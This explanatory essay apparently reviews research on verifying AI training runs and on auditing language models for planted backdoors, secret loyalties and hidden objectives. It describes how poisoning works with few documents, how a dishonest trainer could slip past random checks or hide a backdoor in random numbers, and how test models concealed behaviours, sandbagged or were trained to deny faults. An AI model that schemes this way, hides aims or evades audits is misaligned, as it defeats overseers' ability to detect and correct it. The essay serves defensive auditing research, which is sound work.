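The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs. In tests on a smaller model, it detected substituted, added and missing data almost every time once the amounts were large enough for effective poisoning. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model's answers while preserving its fingerprint, and every altered model they report failed the check.

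The system can also keep data private. A verifier can use a passage's fingerprint to check whether the passage was in the training data, without seeing the rest of the data. A consortium with a confidential dataset could use this to show that it had left out certain documents. It would still need to persuade people that the undisclosed data was harmless.

The method's low overhead depends on the assumption that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify the program that signs the records and replays the steps. This is a strong assumption because the program contains the secret keys and runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code, but a developer who still managed to extract the keys could produce a valid certificate for a run that never happened. A version based on zero-knowledge proofs would not need the assumption, but it would be slower.

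As a test, they gave the program to an AI coding agent based on Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say they have not done a full professional security audit. Eight hours with one agent is little evidence about what a state could do in a year, especially since it might also own the machines.

The certificate also does not cover the weights at the start of the run. Liu and Sharma left these open so that the system could be used for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. The verifier receives the initial weights and has to judge them. If country A had put the aim in the base model, even a perfect certificate for the consortium's fine-tuning would not reveal it. Open-1B does not have this problem, because its initial weights come from the seed and an auditor can recompute them.

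### How much random checking can catch

Suppose that a checker tests each step with probability p, independently of the others. A single false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are k false steps, they all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one, checking 1% | Chance of catching at least one, checking 10% |
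|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Random checking is therefore very effective against a developer who cheats often. The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* also grows stronger with every false step. But the developer decides how many false steps there are. When Liu and Sharma tested corrupted data, they spread the false data evenly over the run, the pattern that random checks catch best.

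A careful cheat would concentrate the poisoned documents in a few training steps. In the main part of its training, Open-1B was trained on about 4.7 million word fragments at each step. If 250 poisoned documents had 1,000 fragments each, they would all fit into one step and take up about 5% of it. A model might not retain much from a single exposure, so the cheat might prefer to spread them over 20 steps. Checking 1% of the steps at random would still miss all 20 about four times in five.

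A developer could swap in a doctored model by falsifying a single training step. It would train honestly up to some point, substitute the doctored model and continue honestly from there, so every later step would replay correctly. Statistical checks on checkpoints look for the sudden large change in weights that might reveal a swap, but a developer who started the doctored model from a recent checkpoint could keep the change small. Replaying a random 1% of the steps would then have a 1% chance of catching the false one.

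Complete coverage is therefore worth much more than a large sample. If someone honest replays every step, the chance of catching one false step rises to 100%. But a single auditor could hardly do this. Donaghy and colleagues measured the speed of one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, one of the GPUs working alone would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. The researchers propose dividing the work among many people, each of whom certifies a few steps.

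The volunteers would need to coordinate. If 80,957 people each picked one of the 80,957 steps at random, about 37% of the steps would have no auditor, because many people would pick the same steps. It would take around 915,000 random picks to bring the expected number of unchecked steps down to one. With a public list of who has taken which step, 80,957 audits are enough to cover every step once. A dishonest auditor could sign off a false step without checking it, so each step should have several auditors from different countries or institutions. They don't all have to be honest, because once one of them reports a mismatch, anyone can replay that step and see who is right.

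Publishing the tools for an audit does not ensure that anyone will do one. Most people who followed Marin only watched, and replaying someone else's training steps is duller than designing a model. A consortium that wants the whole run checked would probably have to pay for the work or require each member to check a fixed share.

### What a true record leaves open

If auditors have reproduced every step of the railway model's training, including post-training, they can rule out that the engineer swapped the examples, because the harmless public copies would have produced different weights. But the tainted assessments could still have been in the public data all along. The hashes would then match, because the model did learn from those assessments.

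An audit shows which documents a model could have learned a bias from, but not which biases those documents contain. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit, though it does not remove biases, lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. Open-1B's documents come from a collection of 332 million, which the team assembled from four public datasets that others had already cleaned, adding only a few light filters. If someone had planted pages in one of those datasets years earlier, the audit would confirm only that the model had trained on them.

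An audit also doesn't show why the developers made their choices. Auditors could confirm that a consortium gave one country's trade press exactly three times the weight of another's in the training data, but not whether the developers meant to favour the first country's firms.

A verified record makes a search of the data more useful. If a searcher finds a suspicious document in the verified sequence, they know that the model trained on it and at which step, so they can compare the checkpoints from before and after that step. Without verification, the developers could have removed the document from the public copy before anyone looked.

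## Searching published data and models for planted aims

Even with a complete and accurate record, inspectors have to find the hidden aim in the training data or the finished model. Researchers have tested how hard this is by planting behaviours in models and having human or automated auditors look for them.

### How little poison is enough

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoning pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the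 trigger and then write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. In this experiment the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 word fragments each, and the largest models read 260 billion fragments in all:

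250 × 1,680 = 420,000

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 620 times as much text.

A subtle aim may need much more training data than a crude behaviour such as writing gibberish on cue. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a politician and, for comparison, a simple backdoor. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only about 70% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Both findings favour inspectors, because an attacker who needs more poisoned data leaves more of it for them to find.

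Even so, inspectors have little hope of finding 250 documents by reading samples. Suppose the 332 million documents in Open-1B's collection included 250 poisoned ones. If inspectors read n documents at random, their chance of coming across at least one follows the same rule as random checks of training steps:

P = 1 − (1 − 250/332,000,000)ⁿ

They would have to read about 920,000 documents for an even chance of finding a planted one, and about 4 million for a 95% chance. At a minute per document, that would take one person roughly 8 and 37 years of full-time work respectively. They would also have to recognise the document when they reached it, which is easy if it is a page of gibberish but not if it is a slanted tender assessment.

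Automatic filters can check an entire dataset, but they make mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker can compensate by planting a thousand times as much. By their estimate this would be 287 million fragments, or about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion that might be used to train a very large model. Their calculation considers only the text that gets past the filter, but inspectors can also examine what it rejects. An attacker who planted 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter would leave 249,750 among the rejected documents, where someone could notice that they had a lot in common.

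False alarms are the larger problem when an attack is small. If a filter wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would flag 332,000 clean documents in the Open-1B collection along with the 250 poisoned ones, so only about one in 1,300 flagged documents would be poisoned. Checking them all would take one person three years, which is much less than 37. Several institutions could share the work, but a project would still need a strong reason to do it.

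### Reading the data for its effects

Post-training datasets are much smaller, and inspectors can read some of them in full. In the hypothetical railway case, one person could read the contractor's few thousand examples in about a month. But someone who has read every example may still not know what the model will learn from them.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict how small datasets would change a model's behaviour. Each dataset had about 150 questions and answers, and its effect was unrelated to its apparent subject. For example, a model trained on answers to everyday questions responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The machine-learning researchers looked at examples from each dataset and guessed which of eight behaviours it would cause, including resisting shutdown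 and writing like someone from the nineteenth century.

The 21 researchers who passed an attention check guessed correctly in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour they had built each dataset to produce, the participants scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so more time might have helped. But they had a list of possible answers, which an inspector wouldn't have.

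A frontier AI model scored 86% on the same task, but it named the intended behaviour in only 57% of trials. The higher score overstates its ability because, when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which happened to be true of two thirds of the datasets. Even so, 57% is far better than the people managed, and a model can read day and night, so it would be sensible for inspectors to let models do the first reading.

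Ye and colleagues searched for data with surprising effects, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. But ordinary data can also have surprising effects by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset on business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, and that turned out after release to have made the model less honest. If a company's staff can miss such an effect in data they chose themselves, outsiders with a published copy will miss some too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that some poisoning survives data screening even when the screener knows what the attacker is trying to do.

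### Auditing models that favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger searched both their models and the models' data, so their experiment allows a comparison of the two methods. The models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, encouraged users to carry out extreme acts such as sabotage or political violence when these would benefit one particular politician. At all three sizes, they did so in about 70% of conversations where the user held the relevant extreme views. The rate was at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit, and at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views.

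The black-box audits had five levels, which differed in how much the auditor knew. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that they can have secret loyalties. At the third, the auditor also knew which kind of user triggered the loyalty. At the fourth, the auditor knew the principal but not the kind of user, and at the fifth, the auditor knew both.

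Lamerton and Roger ran five static tests, so called because they wrote the prompts in advance. Each test used ten prompts, three times each. At the first three levels, the tests found nothing in any of the models. Even an auditor who knew exactly which users to imitate got no sign of the loyalty without knowing whom it served. At the fourth level, some of the tests began to work:

| Static test, with the principal known | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
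|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Write the beginning of its answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the beginning of its private notes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Have it continue plain text, outside a chat | 1 of 30 | 0 | 4 of 30 |
| Have it write the user's messages too | 3 of 30 | 0 | 2 of 30 |

The best result was 5 answers out of 30, or 17%. With so few answers per test, the differences between the three models mean little. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones during training, no static test at this level revealed the loyalty more than once in 30 answers.

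Petri, an automated auditor that adapts its questions over many turns of conversation, did no better until it was given both the principal and the condition. It then brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anything had been planted in it, so questions that are leading enough can make a model appear to have a planted loyalty when it has none.

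Auditors can guard against this by repeating the audit with other names. When Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians, the model with 7 billion weights scored higher for its real principal on three of Petri's four measures. An auditor with the right suspicion can therefore confirm it, but testing every possible suspicion would take far more work. With 50 plausible principals, 100 plausible conditions and 20 audits for each combination, the auditor would need to run 100,000 audits.

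Simple black-box tests can find cruder backdoors. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer from a model back to it as the next question, so that the conversation drifted toward whatever the model had learned most recently. This exposed planted backdoors in five of six small models, starting from requests as harmless as a joke or a coffee recipe. But these backdoors were triggered by a single word and made the model print an openly malicious message. The test works only if someone recognises the bad output, which would be hard if the model's advice only slightly favoured one supplier.

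Lamerton and Roger's search of the training data went better. They randomly sampled 100 conversations from each training mix and asked an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how worrying each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the mix was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. The monitor found these conversations without needing to be told the principal, and finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

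The result rests on only 15 top-rated conversations. The 95% confidence intervals, about 36% to 92% for the 5 of 7 and about 6% to 79% for the 1 of 3, are too wide to establish that the monitor became less precise as the poison became rarer. The first sample of 100 would have contained about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave most of them a lower rating. The poison was also conspicuous, since it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Even in the most diluted mix, the share of poison was nearly 20,000 times that in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models. At the concentration in their data, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poison.

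### What access to weights and data adds

Lamerton and Roger did not look inside their models, but an earlier experiment compared auditors who could look inside a model with auditors who could not. It was an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and other groups try to discover what it is. Marks and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used during post-training, and to conceal this.

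*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game in which four teams investigated a model and three identified its hidden objective. The three successful teams had the weights and the training data. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The game is the best-known evidence that access helps auditors, but it compares three teams with one, on a single model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

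In a later game run by the UK AI Security Institute, models concealed abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods, even those that used the models' internal activity, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

Probes are the simplest of the white-box tools. While the model processes an input x, the auditor records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers h(x), then multiplies it by a fixed list u of the same length to get a score, h(x) · u. To choose u, researchers record the activity for contrasting prompts and find the direction in which the two groups differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that MacDiarmid and colleagues used such a probe in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor, and built it without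 any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) puts its accuracy at an AUC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. But the probe can reveal the backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, which an auditor may never happen to use, so it is better suited to watching a system in use than to inspecting one beforehand. Other probes, such as those in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), were trained on labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't supply.

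Feature analysis tries to translate a model's activity into concepts that people can read. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity h from a large dictionary of patterns, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the patterns and the a's are their weights, nearly all zero for any one input. They then label each pattern based on the texts that activate it. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. An automated auditor that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With feature analysis, the auditor found active patterns for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. In another model, which faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the patterns pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked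 generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

### Auditing tools compared across many models

A game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, steering users into emotional attachment, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

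With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for one unusual way of questioning the target. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the beginning of its answers was written for it. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent hardly used them. It never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where it could have.

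White-box tools were less useful. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points, apparently because they gave the agent false leads. One tool, which pushes a model's internal activity toward honesty, cut success to 22.3% overall because models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

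Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and they recommend combining white-box methods with audits of the training data. These results don't support such a sharp contrast between black-box and white-box methods. Open weights still matter, because the most successful "black-box" tools are ones that a company's chat window usually doesn't offer. For example, Draganov and colleagues could write the beginning of a model's answers only for open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can do this as often as they like.

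Shenoy and colleagues made better use of the weights. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one base model, then trained a small add-on, an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, versus 53% for the next best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead over black-box tools is uncertain, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best one. More impressively, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had learned to deny their behaviour.

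The adapter has two weaknesses that matter for hidden aims. When Shenoy and colleagues used it on a model trained like the one in the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them. It also works best on behaviour added after the adapter's base model was finished. In one test, the adapter produced a correct description in 22% to 26% of answers when the behaviour was new, but in only 8% to 10% when the base model already had it. The adapter would therefore be less useful to a consortium that built on a compromised base model.

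In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed a possible source of error in such comparisons, which is that a white-box tool may seem to work when the auditor could have got the same answer just by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their real rule, some confidently described a false one, and some gave no explanation. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

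When models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanations worked best, and the auditor predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly. When the explanations were false, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly worse than ignoring them. Only gradient-based white-box tools helped consistently. Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the decision, and using them improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Feature analysis and several other methods made no reliable difference.

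Opening up the model brought much more than a few points' improvement in identifying which facts a rule depended on. On a combined measure of facts correctly named and facts missed, the best gradient tool scored 78.4% for models that gave no explanation, against 61.6% without any tool. An inspector of the railway model would mostly want to know whether the bidder's country affects the score at all, and could work out the exact rule later.

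All these benchmarks use artificially planted behaviours, and researchers disagree about which way this biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces, so real hidden aims may be harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs that real aims may be easier to detect. Some test models had lost general ability during the planting, and one white-box tool worked better on models that had stayed closer to normal. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

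The auditor's skill matters too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that people have used internal tools to uncover hidden objectives, while automated agents struggle to draw conclusions from the same evidence. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might get more from the same tools. For now, a 59% success rate with ten guesses per attempt is useful for finding problems but a weak basis for concluding that a model has no hidden aims. Mathematicians have also proved that some backdoors can't be found.

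### The labour of a search

In the railway case, the consortium's inspectors would have an advantage that Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly lacked, because the list of suspects is short: the six member countries and their companies. Inspectors could submit the same bid twice, changing only the bidder's country, and compare the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, when the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of σ, they need about

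n ≈ 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

pairs of bids. Suppose the model marks foreign bids down by 1 point out of 100, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then 784 pairs are enough, and the inspectors would need only the kind of access that any customer has.

Suppose that the hidden aim affects only one tender in 20, perhaps those that mention a particular kind of signal. The average difference falls to 0.05 points, and the inspectors need about 314,000 pairs. A computer could run that many, but such a small difference could have innocent causes, such as the model having read more about one country's firms, and the inspectors would struggle to tell these apart from a planted aim.

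Published data can reduce the work further. If the inspectors see one kind of signal recurring in the contractor's examples, they can test tenders with that signal separately, and 784 pairs are again enough. Even if they notice nothing, they can train a small model on the contractor's examples and give it the same test. Ye and colleagues found that 72% of their datasets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried, but only 53% of the datasets that had fooled all their automated readers did. With the published code and weights, the inspectors could also repeat the post-training without the contractor's examples and see whether the tilt disappears. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than a suspicious passage in the data.

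This makes published data most useful at the post-training stage, where datasets are small and their suppliers can be identified. Inspectors have a realistic chance of finding planted examples in pretraining text only once they know what they are looking for. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that finding the examples behind a known behaviour should be easier than screening for every possible behaviour, but they still list it as an unsolved problem.

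The work would take a few specialists some months, mostly spent deciding what to test and checking false leads. A company could buy such an audit under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything, but publication lets people with different suspicions try their own tests. This matters because Lamerton and Roger's static tests worked only for auditors who already suspected the right principal. Auditors would have to repeat the tests for each new release. Computers can rerun the paired bids overnight, but people have to judge any new training data.

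## Mathematical limits on inspection

Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, an inspector with the weights, the code and the training data could not tell whether the model contained a backdoor. Auditors will get better tools, and their success rates on benchmarks will probably rise, but that would not be enough for these models.

### What "undetectable" means

The proofs compare an honest trainer, who follows an agreed procedure, with a dishonest one, whose model looks the same but comes with a secret key. The key lets its owner control the model through small changes to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan-approval model. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits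 of the amount, that guarantees approval. In the railway case, a supplier with the key could get a high score for any bid by adjusting a few insignificant digits.

An inspector receives one model and has to decide whether its trainer was honest or planted a backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only send inputs and read outputs have no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. It is white-box undetectable if inspectors cannot tell the two apart even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

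To measure how well a test works, cryptographers use its advantage:

advantage = P(alarm, if backdoored) − P(alarm, if honest)

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. If both kinds of model are equally common, the test is right 55% of the time, which is (1 + 0.1)/2.

A backdoor can then be computationally or statistically undetectable. It is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower test might succeed, for example by trying every possible key, but it would take too long to be practical. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test has more than a small advantage, however much computing power the inspector has.

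### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can add a backdoor to any model that cannot feasibly be detected by querying the model. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does. An inspector who can read the weights might still notice this backdoor, because the method does not disguise it there. Further training would not necessarily remove it. The paper also proves that a trainer can make any network immune to change by gradient descent, the usual training method, while keeping its answers the same. However, a network that never changed during training would look suspicious.

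The white-box result covers much simpler models, but it matters more for openness. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The trainer must run a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data, and controls only the random numbers. Inspectors see the finished model, the data and even the random numbers, but no efficient test can detect whether the model has a backdoor. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption.

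A project could keep a promise to publish its system's algorithms and stages of development and still hide a backdoor. It could release complete and accurate code, data, random numbers and weights, and volunteers could replay every step of the training and get exactly the published weights. They would find nothing in the code or the documents, because nobody had tampered with either. The backdoor would be in the random numbers, which everyone expects to look like noise.

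The theorem applies more to a dishonest trainer than to an outsider who poisons the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably not meet this strong standard of undetectability, because statistical methods can pick up the traces it leaves in a model. The trainer also takes a risk each time someone uses the backdoor, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can learn to alter others in the same way.

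An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful to its owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for one of the two white-box backdoors from 2022, an efficient method can find stronger manipulations without the key than the key provides. People could still manipulate the bank's model, but the company that trained it would have no special ability to do so.

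### When no test at all can tell

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for networks with many layers, in which the trainer does have a special hold. It applies under three conditions:

- The first layer turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m. Its weights are random draws from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The later layers do not stretch or shrink the distances between their inputs too much.
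- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

The key in this case lets its owner change an input considerably while the output stays almost the same. Someone could use it to make a security system treat two different things as one. The owner's power is a ratio: how close an outsider without the key can bring the outputs for two different inputs, divided by how close the owner can bring them. A power of 1,000 means that the owner can bring them 1,000 times closer. Leaving out several factors, the result is:

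largest advantage of any test ≈ √(m/n)

owner's power ≈ 2^(n/m)

Suppose the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100. Then √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so an inspector with unlimited computing power would be right about 55% of the time. The owner's power would be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the formulas omit logarithms and constants. Restoring the logarithm in the first formula raises 0.1 to about 0.21, and the inspector's success rate to about 61%. The second figure changes much more, because the full formula divides it by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by a factor for the distortion in the later layers. With a common setting for the units in those layers, each layer can reduce the figure by another factor of 100. Ten layers would leave a guaranteed power of about 10 million, and with 14 the guarantee would disappear.

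Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test that has a small advantage over guessing, in which the inspector adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In an example with a million weights, the total for an honest model is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A backdoored model's total is on average only about 100 lower, so the test would be right about 51% of the time. A cryptographer would not call that advantage negligible, but it is little use to an inspector who has only one model to judge.

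The experiments in the paper are small. In one, the researchers trained a network on pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little. In tests on single-layer networks they planted much stronger backdoors, and three search methods without the key fell short of the key's power by a factor of more than 100 million. But a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but have not proved it.

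### How far the theorems reach

These proofs do not cover today's language models. They require a random layer that stays fixed, but training normally adjusts every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies another obstacle. Mathematicians can describe exactly what an honest model should look like when its weights come from a known random distribution, but nobody has such a description for trained weights. The old proof therefore does not extend to trained models, but this does not give inspectors a way to find backdoors in them.

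Other researchers have extended the white-box result to language models in theory, using a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out what it does. The technique is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled programs, which would be hard to justify in a project that promised openness. They also report that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* itself proves a computational result for trained image classifiers. This narrows the gap between the theorems and real systems, at least for images.

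The theorems also don't cover every kind of hidden aim. They concern backdoors that are triggered by specially altered inputs and leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. If the railway model marked down every foreign bid, it would differ from an honest model on ordinary bids, and the test with paired bids could expose it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

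A user can sometimes get reliable answers from a faulty program without knowing which of its answers are wrong. For example, a program for adding numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock, might give wrong answers for 15% of sums, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program calculate 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then add the results, 27 and 23. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error becomes very unlikely.

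Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work on a model if the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern. The pattern can be a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes small decision trees. Because this assumption is about the task, the methods work however the attacker built the model, provided that it is accurate on most inputs. Users can check this on a sample. They only need to ask the model questions, so the defence works equally well on closed and open models.

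The defence sacrifices some accuracy. In the basic version for linear functions, if a task has 50 input numbers, a user who wants an answer within 1 point of the right one needs a model that is within 0.001 points on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that 1-point margin, which might be enough to decide a close tender. A refined version removes any consistent bias, but only if the errors in the real-world data are not deliberate.

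No one has shown that a language model's advice follows this kind of pattern. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

### Choosing the random numbers in public

Both white-box results depend on the trainer controlling the random numbers. If a public procedure chose them instead, the trainer should be unable to use this particular method. This is an inference from the theorems, and nobody has proved it for training a large model.

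According to Srivastava and colleagues, random numbers affect the order of the training data, the initial weights, and dropout, which sets some of a network's values to zero at random. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to prevent tampering with these numbers. The inspector can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several parties can draw them together by a method that works as long as one party is honest.

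Auditors already have a procedure that a consortium could adapt. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how they publish a statement S and wait for a beacon, a public source of random numbers, to issue a new value R. They then compute

seed = hash(S, R)

and use the seed to choose their sample. Election auditors similarly fix the list of ballots before they draw from it. An AI project could put fingerprints of its code, data and settings in S, then derive all its random numbers from the seed.

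The beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). Users who do not trust it can combine its output with other sources, and the result is random if at least one source is. The six countries in the railway consortium could each contribute a number, if each committed to it before seeing the others'.

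The project must fix its data before the random seed is drawn. Choi and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows the initial weights in advance can construct or reorder examples to push the model in a chosen direction. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) points out that an unpredictable seed also prevents a trainer from preparing a model beforehand and presenting it as the result of the new run.

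The inference holds up well against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. If the first layer came from a public draw, the trainer, like everyone else, would have to find a key for weights they had not chosen, and the proof assumes that no efficient method can do this. Preparing a key in advance would almost certainly fail, because the chance that a random first layer fits a given key is roughly 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the example with 10,000 inputs.

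Given these odds, a published seed would probably provide most of the protection even without a beacon. The inspectors in the 2022 theorem see the random numbers but have no rule that generates them. If a standard rule generates every number from a short seed, a dishonest trainer can only try different seeds. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which allows about 4.3 billion attempts per dataset. That many attempts would make no practical difference to odds of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Open-1B, whose random numbers depend only on their position and a seed that the team chose, would already be well protected against this backdoor. This argument assumes that the rule behaves like a truly random source. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which derives its random numbers from a fingerprint of the data, makes a similar assumption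 about hash functions and acknowledges that real ones do not satisfy it.

A free choice of seed is more dangerous when the trainer only wants a slight bias. Suppose honest post-training runs differ by chance in how they score country A's bids, with a standard deviation of half a point. A trainer who made 100 versions with different seeds and released the one that most favoured A could expect a tilt of about 1.25 points without planting anything. The number of versions is realistic, since Marin's team made over 100 post-trained versions of one model for legitimate reasons. A beacon would not prevent this if the trainer could ask for another draw whenever they disliked the result. The consortium would have to register each run before its draw and publish the results of every run, including any it abandoned.

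Public randomness also doesn't constrain the trainer's other choices. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their three remedies don't help unless the trainer supplies only computing power. They leave open the considerably harder problem of a trainer who also contributes expertise. Most AI developers choose their own data and methods, and someone could add 250 poisoned documents to a dataset without controlling the random numbers.

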